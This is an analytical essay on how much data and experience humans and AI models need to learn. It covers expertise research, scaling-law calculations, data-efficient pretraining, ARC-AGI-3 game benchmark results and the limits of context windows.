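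The order of lessons, by contrast, would matter to almost any learner. A beginner who doesn't know how the pieces move can't learn much from a lecture on chess endgames. The experience is sequential in this respect, but a teacher can write the syllabus in advance, and a quick pupil could still finish it in half the time.

A syllabus can't fully replace a teacher who watches the pupil. In research that Ericsson and colleagues cite, the average student with a personal tutor did better than 98% of students in ordinary classes. A tutor can see which mistake a student is making, set an exercise for it, and choose the next exercise based on how that one goes. Learners who choose their own practice must also adjust it to their results. In experiments on memory for digits, a person who simply kept repeating the numbers barely improved, while another who found a better method improved more than tenfold.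 Such practice is sequential because nobody can choose the next exercise well without seeing the result of the last, though each round may take only minutes.

Learners cannot speed up outcomes that take years to arrive. Suppose an investor backs five new companies a year and learns after seven years whether each was a good choice. After ten years, the investor has seen 15 results, fewer than a batter gets in ten minutes of practice. If the investor then changes strategy, the first results of the new strategy arrive seven years later. Ericsson and colleagues argue that without adequate feedback even highly motivated people improve very little, so a long career in such a field may teach less than its length suggests.

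Specialists partly avoid the delay by learning from other people's experience as well as their own. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2007) found that reading books and using databases of past games were important for reaching a high level. An investor can study a hundred old deals in a month without waiting for the outcomes, though the records may leave out why the founders made their choices or what they were like to deal with.

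### Is specialisation expensive or cheap?

The same facts about human specialists support two opposite conclusions about general intelligence.

One interpretation is that general competence should take an enormous amount of experience, because it covers a great many fields and even people, who are very efficient learners, need years to master each one. Support for this comes from evidence that expertise transfers poorly. Ericsson and colleagues report that experts who are very fast within their own field are no faster than other people on general tests of speed, and that their exceptional memory disappears outside that field. If little carries over, a chess master who takes up surgery has to start close to the beginning.

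On one reading, a good learner with a broad base needs very little data for each new field, since a person with 200 million words of general experience becomes a specialist with perhaps 20 million more. Patel makes a similar argument, noting that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language and that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. These examples are weaker evidence about expertise, because 20 hours produces a beginner and a new programming language resembles the ones a programmer already knows.

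Both readings can be true if they are about different quantities. A learner that had to master a thousand fields, at 10,000 hours each, would need 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years without a break. Those hours would contain only 20 billion words, at most about 0.2% of what Patel estimates frontier models train on. The reading that expertise requires a lot of experience is therefore much stronger as a claim about time, or about the kind of experience, than as a claim about the amount of text. The time required also depends on whether one system can pool what many specialists learn in parallel.

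The hours that successful specialists put in probably understate what an average person would need, because people tend to choose fields that suit them and many who progress slowly give up. A general learner can't choose only the fields it finds easy. But many of those hours were routine work that taught the specialists little, as the typesetters' sudden improvement suggests, so a learner that spent its time better might need far fewer.

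The most direct test would measure how long accomplished specialists take to master a second, unrelated field. If a concert pianist needs another 10,000 hours to become a chess master, that would suggest each field requires its own long training. If the pianist needs only 2,000, and a third field takes even less, specialists probably rely heavily on a broad base of earlier learning. Researchers would have to assign the new field at random, since people who choose to switch probably expect to do well. They would also need to compare the specialists with beginners of the same age and education, because late starters seem to be at a disadvantage in chess whatever else they know.

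A second experiment could separate the need for data from the need to wait. Trainee investors could study archived deals and see each outcome right after choosing. If they then chose as well as colleagues who had spent ten years waiting for their own results, those colleagues had learned nothing extra from the delay. If they did worse, researchers would need to find out what the records lacked. It might be a detail that nobody wrote down, or the experience of living with a decision and having to correct it along the way.

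The findings on early breadth could also help, but only once researchers know why breadth is associated with later success. Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied practice may improve a person's capacity to learn, which would support the view that broad experience reduces the data needed to learn a specialty. They also suggest that it may help people find the field that suits them best. In that case, the years spent on other sports helped athletes choose a sport and are weak evidence of how much data it takes to learn one.

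## How much more data do machines need than people, and why?

A general upbringing provides 200 million words, and specialising adds perhaps 20 million more. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference from a general upbringing close to a millionfold. Patel's examples include a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours and a person who learns to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet taught robots to do complex, open-ended work.

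Hardly anyone disputes that the raw numbers are far apart, but many people doubt that they measure the same thing.

### Checking the figures

At Patel's hourly rate, a person awake 15 hours a day takes in 197 million words in 18 years, which matches Patel's figure of about 200 million. Some estimates for children are lower. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults, which extrapolates to tens of millions by age 12. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, rounds the total to 100 million words by age 13. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, argues that a child takes in fewer than 100 million tokens before it can speak and understand language. Patel's figure could be several times too high, in which case the gap between machines and people would be even wider.

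The machine figure is less certain. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the human total, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, 180,000 times the human total. A millionfold gap would take 200 trillion tokens, which is possible for the leading closed models, but their developers don't publish how many tokens they use. A gap of about a hundred thousandfold is easier to defend.

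The driving comparison is less reliable. A teenager who practices for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. But the cars covered many of those miles after the software could already drive, so the totals don't show how many miles it needed in order to learn. A driverless taxi also has to be much safer than a teenager who has just passed a driving test.

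Patel claims that the gap is still at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold even after counting a teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take about 3,800 times as long, but Waymo's 200 million would take only about 76 times as long. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio to very roughly 1,000. Patel's claim therefore depends on counting either simulated driving or all the miles that Tesla's customers have driven.

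### Did evolution do the training?

A common objection is that evolution gave people a head start by shaping the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining may only let a model catch up.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms, or 2 bits. That makes 0.75 gigabytes, less than the 3 gigabytes given in the essay. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, almost 17,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Genes can't specify the strength of each connection, so the brain must set most of these strengths during a person's life.

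This rules out inherited weights, but not useful inherited knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes up 1.6 megabytes, and the genome could hold more than 400 times that. It must also describe the rest of the body, but a small part of the genome could still hold strong expectations about objects, faces or other people's intentions.

Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the quantities that the brain tries to reduce as it learns. Inborn rewards such as curiosity could serve a similar purpose and take very little space to encode. DeepMind's Agent57, which gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test set. These included *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the game's own rewards are so rare that earlier agents had barely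 made progress.

If evolution helped in this way, the objection explains why people learn more from each word than machines do, but it doesn't remove the gap. Developers would still need to find an equivalent for machines.

### Do sights and sounds make up the difference?

The 200 million tokens cover only language. Patel accepts that adding everything a person sees, hears and feels would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By other counts, a person receives more data than a language model does, as in this comparison with a training set of 40 trillion tokens.

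| What one counts for the person | Person | Model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 18 | 200 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, by 200,000 times |
| All the senses by age 18 (Patel's estimate) | 10 billion to several hundred billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Model, by about 100 to 4,000 times |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, by 15 times |

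The last row starts from measurements of guinea pig retinas, which suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the calculation uses 12 million for both and multiplies that by 200 million waking seconds. It assumes 4 bits per token of text. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has popularised an estimate about 13 times higher, mostly because it assumes each nerve fibre carries ten bytes per second instead of ten bits. All these figures overstate how much a child could learn from its eyes, because one moment looks much like the next. They also leave out the images and video that many frontier models now train on.

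Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else. By one rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If a person can do without nearly all of that data and still have general intelligence, the amount of sensory data can't be what makes people learn so well.

I find that convincing about quantity, but it doesn't show that the senses are unimportant.

 

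A blind child still handles objects, moves around, and finds out what happens when it drops a cup, while a model trained only on text must infer what "heavy" means from how people use the word. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That claim is less certain, because a child who grows up among fluent signers is surrounded by language too.

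### How much does earlier learning help?

People also bring a great deal of knowledge to each new task. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much this helps by redrawing a simple video game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting shapes, and hid which surfaces a player could stand on. Without the main visual clues, people took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken them less than two. Most of these changes barely affected a reinforcement learning agent playing a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge to lose, such as that ladders are for climbing.

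Some of the most dramatic comparisons ignore this head start. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game *StarCraft II* from about 18 years of recorded human games, followed by roughly 13,300 years of play against copies of itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year, but starts out already understanding armies, maps and scouting.

EfficientZero, introduced in 2021, suggests that a machine can learn quickly even without such knowledge. Researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, starting its network from random weights and giving it about two hours of play on each game. The system learns to predict how its actions will change the game, then uses those predictions to search several moves ahead. It also goes back over old experience with its improved network, so each moment of real play supplies many training examples.

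On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), reached an average of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. A few very high scores inflate the average. It scored about 62,000 in *Asterix*, where the human scored 8,500, but only 100 in *Private Eye*, where the human scored about 70,000. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On nine others, the human outscored every deep reinforcement learning method in the comparison, mostly in games where the player has to explore widely or connect a reward with a much earlier action.

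These results show that neural networks don't always need thousands of times more real experience than people. Sceptics reply that practice inside a learned model still counts as practice, and that a person can't replay a game in their head thousands of times while also playing it. This objection matters for explaining how brains learn, but it matters less to a developer who has plenty of computing power and little real data.

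The fairest test for driving would give a general learning system years of video, games and books, followed by 30 hours in a car. No existing system has learned to drive this way. Those who think earlier learning explains most of the gap answer that the required network may be too big for a car's computer, and that developers still lack some methods for learning during use. Earlier learning explains why the raw driving figures are misleading, but no one has yet shown that a machine with the same background could match a teenager.

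Patel makes a similar point about language models, which have read far more than any person before their later training begins. Developers still hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, and a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times where a student would practise it once or twice. This is weaker evidence of what models need than of what developers do, because a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so it may pay to buy far more examples than the minimum. Models can also pick up some new things from a single example within a session, without further training.

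### Are models learning more than people do?

A frontier model learns dozens of languages, along with law, medicine, programming and the plots of obscure novels. No person knows all of this, so part of the extra data goes toward learning a wider range of things.

But breadth doesn't obviously account for a factor of a hundred thousand. The thousand fields considered earlier come to only 20 billion words. Filling a training set of 15 trillion tokens would take 750,000 specialists, and their fields would overlap heavily.

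Language models also have a different training goal, predicting the exact next token, and by 2022 they were better at it than people. They therefore use much of their data to learn a skill that people never develop, such as guessing how a particular website will word its next sentence. No person reaches the same score, so there is no human amount of data to compare with theirs.

Researchers have also given models a human amount of text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens of web text, about half of Patel's figure for a person. Their best system scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 81% on SciQ, another science test. Guessing gives about 25% on each. An 18-year-old who had paid attention at school should do much better on ARC-Easy. The system had less to learn from than a person, since random web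 pages are a poor substitute for an upbringing and it never saw or touched anything. But it also learned less of what a person would, so breadth does not easily explain this result.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models usually need less data to reach a given level of performance. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times as large as these models, and its size might explain why people need so little data.

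Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, provide a way to test this. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula now known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are the numbers of weights and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every word. The second term is the loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss from limited data.

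Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to N × D. Making the model 1% larger then means using about 1% less data. The larger model lowers the loss by about 1% of α·A/N^α, while the smaller dataset raises it by about 1% of β·B/D^β. At the best possible split, these two effects cancel out:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α)·B/D^β. If the number of weights now becomes unlimited, the size term disappears. A smaller dataset D′ then gives the same loss as before if

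B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β

Solving for the saving in data gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the data saving is a factor of 8.5, which Patel's essay rounds to about ten. The saving is limited because the size term makes up only about half of the avoidable loss, so removing it allows the data term to only roughly double.

The published constants contain a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots on a graph, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the paper made the fit worse. The original constants implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio the team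 had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original advice on how to balance size and data.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives the formula's constants for C4, a large collection of web pages. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, which lets the two affect each other and predicts the loss more accurately. That power cancels out when the saving is derived, so the same formula for the saving applies.

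| Source of the constants | α | β | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, four fits | 0.32 to 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 2.6 to 8.6 times |

A network 20 times as large, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would save even less data. With the corrected constants, it would need about a quarter as much. Unlimited size would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1,000 only if both exponents were about 0.1, far below the values in any of these fits.

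The derivation assumes that the model starts with the best balance of size and data. Patel's figures are consistent with this, since 5 trillion weights at 20 tokens each would require 100 trillion tokens. But developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights and 16 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a saving of about 175 times, mostly because the small model used its data so inefficiently.

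This could matter a great deal for self-driving cars. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses, so training on an enormous amount of driving may be compensating for the network's small size.

The law also describes one family of networks, trained in one way on text that each model sees only once, so it can't be used to predict how much data a differently designed network would need. It is least reliable when there are few tokens per weight, which is the condition most like a human life. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens has 0.000002 tokens per synapse. Besiroglu's team left out five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight because the formula fitted them badly. Some of these models had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar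 computation, so these few results give no sign that size alone makes up for missing data.

### Getting more from scarce text

Training on the same text more than once breaks one of the law's assumptions, and developers have a growing reason to try it. According to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit fell quickly after that. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Making a model larger can have the same effect. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million with standard settings.

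They fixed this with stronger weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising by continually shrinking the weights. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better again, and the team estimated that a model with unlimited weights would match the standard recipe with 2.29 times less text. Averaging many models raised the estimate to the 5.17 times reported earlier. The best system they built, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, needed 3.75 times less text. Averaging probably helps because each network learns different patterns from the same text.

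The data saving was larger for a model that had already been trained on a broad range of text. Kim and colleagues took one with 3 billion weights and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies trained this way and averaged together scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly more than a single model trained once on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They put the saving at 17.5 times. Part of it came from correcting poor training settings, since smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% with the same 4 billion tokens.

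Mandal and colleagues went further with their 100 million tokens. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the training updates and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the previous one's predictions, and the final system combines the copies, giving more weight to those that correct each other's mistakes. After 960 passes over the text, it matched what a plain open-source recipe would achieve with about 12.9 times as much data, or 16 times when measured by test scores. But eight separately trained models with strong weight decay already gave a saving of about 10 times, so most of the gain came from known techniques. The system also processed 96 billion tokens in training and must run many models to produce one answer.

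Smaller improvements can add to these. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested hiding random words in an extra copy of the input, so that the model can't rely on memorised details. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to ones in its training set, then added them to the pretraining data. With up to a trillion training tokens, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement expected from 20 times more original text.

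Most of these experiments used small models and well under 2 billion tokens of original text. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the savings would persist with more data, but nobody has shown that a thirteenfold saving holds at the scale of a frontier model.

### How much of the gap is left?

Suppose a frontier model trains on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as a person encounters. If unlimited model size reduced the data needed by a factor of 7, and better use of the text reduced it by another factor of 13, the model would still need about 800 times as much data as a person. Multiplying the two reductions understates the gap because they overlap. The models that achieved the thirteenfold reduction were already very large for their data, with 18 weights per token.

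Part of that 800-fold gap comes from how the data are counted. The figure includes the data a model needs to cover many subjects and predict exact wording, but it leaves out everything a person learns without language. Nobody knows how large these corrections are, so the remaining gap could be much smaller. The driving figures are even less useful, because they mix practice with years of commercial operation and compare small onboard networks with a brain.

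But counting can't explain the whole gap. A model trained on 100 million tokens learns much less school science than a person who has encountered a similar amount of language, even after hundreds of passes through the text. No general learner has learned to drive in 30 hours, whatever its earlier training. The machines that match people on little data, such as EfficientZero, do so mainly in small worlds where the important consequences arrive quickly.

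Even a modest remaining gap would matter for specialised work. If a machine needed ten times as much experience as a human specialist, a skill that takes a person 10,000 hours to learn would take the machine 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years without a break. A developer could collect that much experience quickly by running a hundred copies at once, provided that what each copy learns is useful to the others.

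## Can models already learn as quickly as people within a session?

A developer trains a model once and can then sell its use billions of times, so slow training may not matter if it produces a fast learner. Patel describes this argument and then criticises it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. On this view, even if training takes a million times as much data as a person needs, users only notice how quickly the finished model learns to handle their own problem. The fair test would then be to give a person and a finished model the same new task and compare how quickly they learn it.

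Cotra had pictured a similar model, trained until it became good at learning, but thought the training might need episodes lasting months or years. If models have become fast learners without such episodes, that part of the case for very long training is weaker.

### Learning with fixed weights

A model can pick up a rule from a few examples in its input. Given "fox → 3, tulip → 5, at → 2, garden →", it will probably continue with 6, the number of letters in "garden", even though nobody stated the rule and the model's weights haven't changed.

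Researchers call the mechanism behind this attention. As the model reads each token, the layers of the network compute two lists of numbers from it, a key *k* and a value *v*, and store both. At a later token, a layer computes a third list, the query *q*, and compares it with all the stored keys. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of attention that goes to token *i* is

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

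The layer then adds up the stored values, each multiplied by its share, so tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence. After the last arrow in the example, the model can draw on all three earlier pairs at once. A new example takes effect immediately, whereas a training update usually shifts each weight only slightly. But the stored keys and values normally last only as long as the session.

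Three examples are enough here because the model can already count letters, more or less, and the examples only have to show that the task calls for counting. Testing whether a model can learn a new rule is harder, because its training data covers so much that it is hard to be sure the rule is new to it.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which consists of 135 small computer games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Each game is a short piece of sequential experience, in which the first level is easy and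 later levels combine rules that the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. An action is a move in the game, so reasoning between moves doesn't count. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, but in practice the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number, which here is 50. A model that takes fewer actions than the person can score at most 115% on a level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that plays the first three perfectly and then gets stuck scores 40%.

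The foundation had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time and used the median number of actions among those who finished the level as the human figure.

In March 2026, every leading model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.5%. By July the record was 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the model could carry different information from one move to the next in each test.

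In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. In the other, called the provider adapter, the developer's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older part of a long session (compaction). The newest scores come from results the foundation released on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

| Model | Own notes only | Retained reasoning and compaction |
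|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient even after models could finish the games. Instead, once a model had worked out how a game functioned, it usually needed about as few actions as a person.

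Astra wrote its notes on each game in shorthand resembling algebra. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms on the board. When the testers also let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools or even a scratch pad, so play with code shows what the model and its software can do together.

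Astra wrote its own tools during play, which makes them better evidence of general ability than tools that people design for particular games. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. On a different game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

### Do the scores compare like with like?

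The human baseline is demanding enough that a model scoring 100% is well ahead of a typical member of the public. The foundation's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two people finished each one. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) ended in a complete solution, and those games are easier than the private ones. The median for each level also excludes people who gave up on it.

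The baseline was higher still at launch, when it was the second-best player's result on each level. In at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution, so one lucky run could set the baseline. In April the foundation switched to the median result and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. These changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

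The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* objects that squaring the ratio puts people and machines on different scales. Squaring certainly makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the slowest permitted pace, would score 0.27%. A score under 1% could therefore mean slow progress in every game or no progress in nearly all of them. This problem is much smaller for high scores.

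Counting only actions also favours a player that thinks for a long time before it moves. The foundation paid people $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they used, so they had little reason to avoid pressing a key just to see what it did. Astra's thinking was expensive, with its 99.9% run costing about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while people received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Actions are still the right measure for tasks where real experience is scarce.

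OpenAI raised a different complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own set-up and 7.8% in the official one. OpenAI calls the gain a tripling, so its own runs without the settings must have scored above 7.8%. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. The foundation now reports both kinds of score.

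A more serious doubt is whether the games are still new to the models. Claude Opus 5 and its successors came out after the format was public, so their developers could have trained them on thousands of similar games. Opus 5 improved over its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle, built from common mechanics, before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

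Even so, the private games deliberately differ from the public ones, and people who have played many video games also start with an advantage. If targeted training explains the scores, slow training still produced a model that learns unfamiliar puzzle games quickly, but it would be less certain that the model could adapt as quickly to an unfamiliar company.

### What the games leave out

The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Six months of full-time work (130 eight-hour days) is about 8,400 times as long. The games are also turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with colleagues who leave, customers who change their minds and a manager who drops the project partway through.

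The goal of a game is hidden but fixed, so once a player has found it, they can confirm it on every later level. At work, people may disagree about the goal, and a good employee sometimes has to notice that the stated one has stopped making sense. After the last level, the player can forget everything because the next game uses different rules, while an engineer who maintains one system for years has to remember what they learned about it.

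ARC Prize concedes most of this and does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. There is also direct evidence that success in the games doesn't carry over fully to a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Models can fall short at work for many reasons, so this result doesn't show that slow learning is the cause.

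### Could six months on a job fit in the context window?

People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to be worth their salary. Patel reports that optimists ask why a model couldn't hold those six months of experience in its context window, the amount of input it can use at once.

Epoch AI has estimated how many tokens that would be. An office worker might read 30,000 tokens a day and think another 60,000, assuming six hours of thought at the speed of speech. Rounded up to 100,000 a day, this comes to 13 million tokens over six months of working days. If the model must watch a screen, at two images a second and 250 tokens an image, the total rises to 1.9 billion.

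GPT-6 Astra accepts 1.05 million tokens and Claude Fable 5.1 a million, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The text from six months is therefore about 13 times too long for either model, and the screen recording is about 1,900 times too long. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, Epoch AI found that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. But that model already accepted a million tokens, so the trend has not continued in these leading models.

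Memory is one reason. For every token in the window, the model must keep the keys and values that attention uses. Patel gives the figure for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as 320 kilobytes per token. This is easy to check. The model has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

Storing 13 million tokens would take about 4.3 terabytes, 30 times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs can store less per token, but the total still grows with each day of work.

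A 13-million-token context window, if one existed, would also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $1 per million tokens for input that it has already processed and stored. At that rate, each request that filled the window would cost $13 before any output, and an agent making 500 such requests would cost $6,500 a day. Fable 5.1's rate of 25 cents would reduce this to about $1,600 a day, which is still more than most employees cost.

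Patel compares the 320 kilobytes with what training leaves in the weights. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

70 × 10⁹ × 16 / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context window therefore stores about 35 million times as much information per token as the weights do. Patel thinks this is one reason models learn so much faster within a session than in training.

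The arithmetic is right, but it compares storage space, and most of that space holds nothing new. The keys and values are determined by the text and the weights, so the model could recompute them at any time. Llama 3 has about 128,000 different tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of new information. The other 2.6 million bits are the model's existing knowledge, computed in advance so that it can be used quickly. Training keeps 0.075 bits per token, so a session keeps at most about 230 times as much, or 40 times as much at the more realistic figure of 3 bits per token, rather than millions of times as much.

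### Compression and notes

If the whole record won't fit in the context window, the model has to shorten it. This happens even in the games, where an eight-minute puzzle can overflow the largest windows. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell a million-token window holds 244 frames, and ARC Prize quotes Astra's notes from frame 708 of one game.

Astra's scores depended heavily on the method. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with its own notes and 98.0% with retained reasoning and compaction. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. On games it solved both ways, the runs with retained reasoning also used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things twice. Its notes were precise but often left out something it later needed.

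However, models' notes have improved quickly. Models that could keep only their notes went from scoring under 1% to 81.2% in nine months. Some of that gain must come from better reasoning, but a model can't get through several levels that build on each other with poor notes.

A third approach is to store everything outside the context window and have the model look up what it needs. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers in this year's ARC Prize with a system that stores the complete game history and lets the model search it with code. The record can grow to any size because the model reads only the parts it retrieves. The approach works less well if the model doesn't search when it should.

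This could matter a great deal over six months. People seem to retain very little of what they take in. At the rate of 10 bits per second discussed earlier, a worker takes in about 37 million bits in six months of work. If they keep 3% or 4% of that, as the rough figures for chess masters suggest, what they keep would fit in about 400,000 tokens, less than half of a current window. On that estimate, the window is already big enough for what an experienced employee knows, leaving aside physical skills. The hard part is choosing what to keep in the first month, before anyone knows which details will matter in the sixth.

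### How much can a session replace training?

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill at all, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having a student try it once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next student, who has never held a saxophone. The comparison is convincing for skills that depend on practice, such as hearing when a note is slightly flat, but less convincing for much office work. A new accountant can immediately use good notes about a client's odd invoices, because the accountant already knows how to read an invoice.

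Models can also perform badly in long sessions. Epoch AI noted that models in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, sometimes lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that a model may do worse on long inputs if its developer trained it on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skill at short tasks doesn't transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, since Amodei was talking about the length of the input, and a long task can consist of many short inputs.

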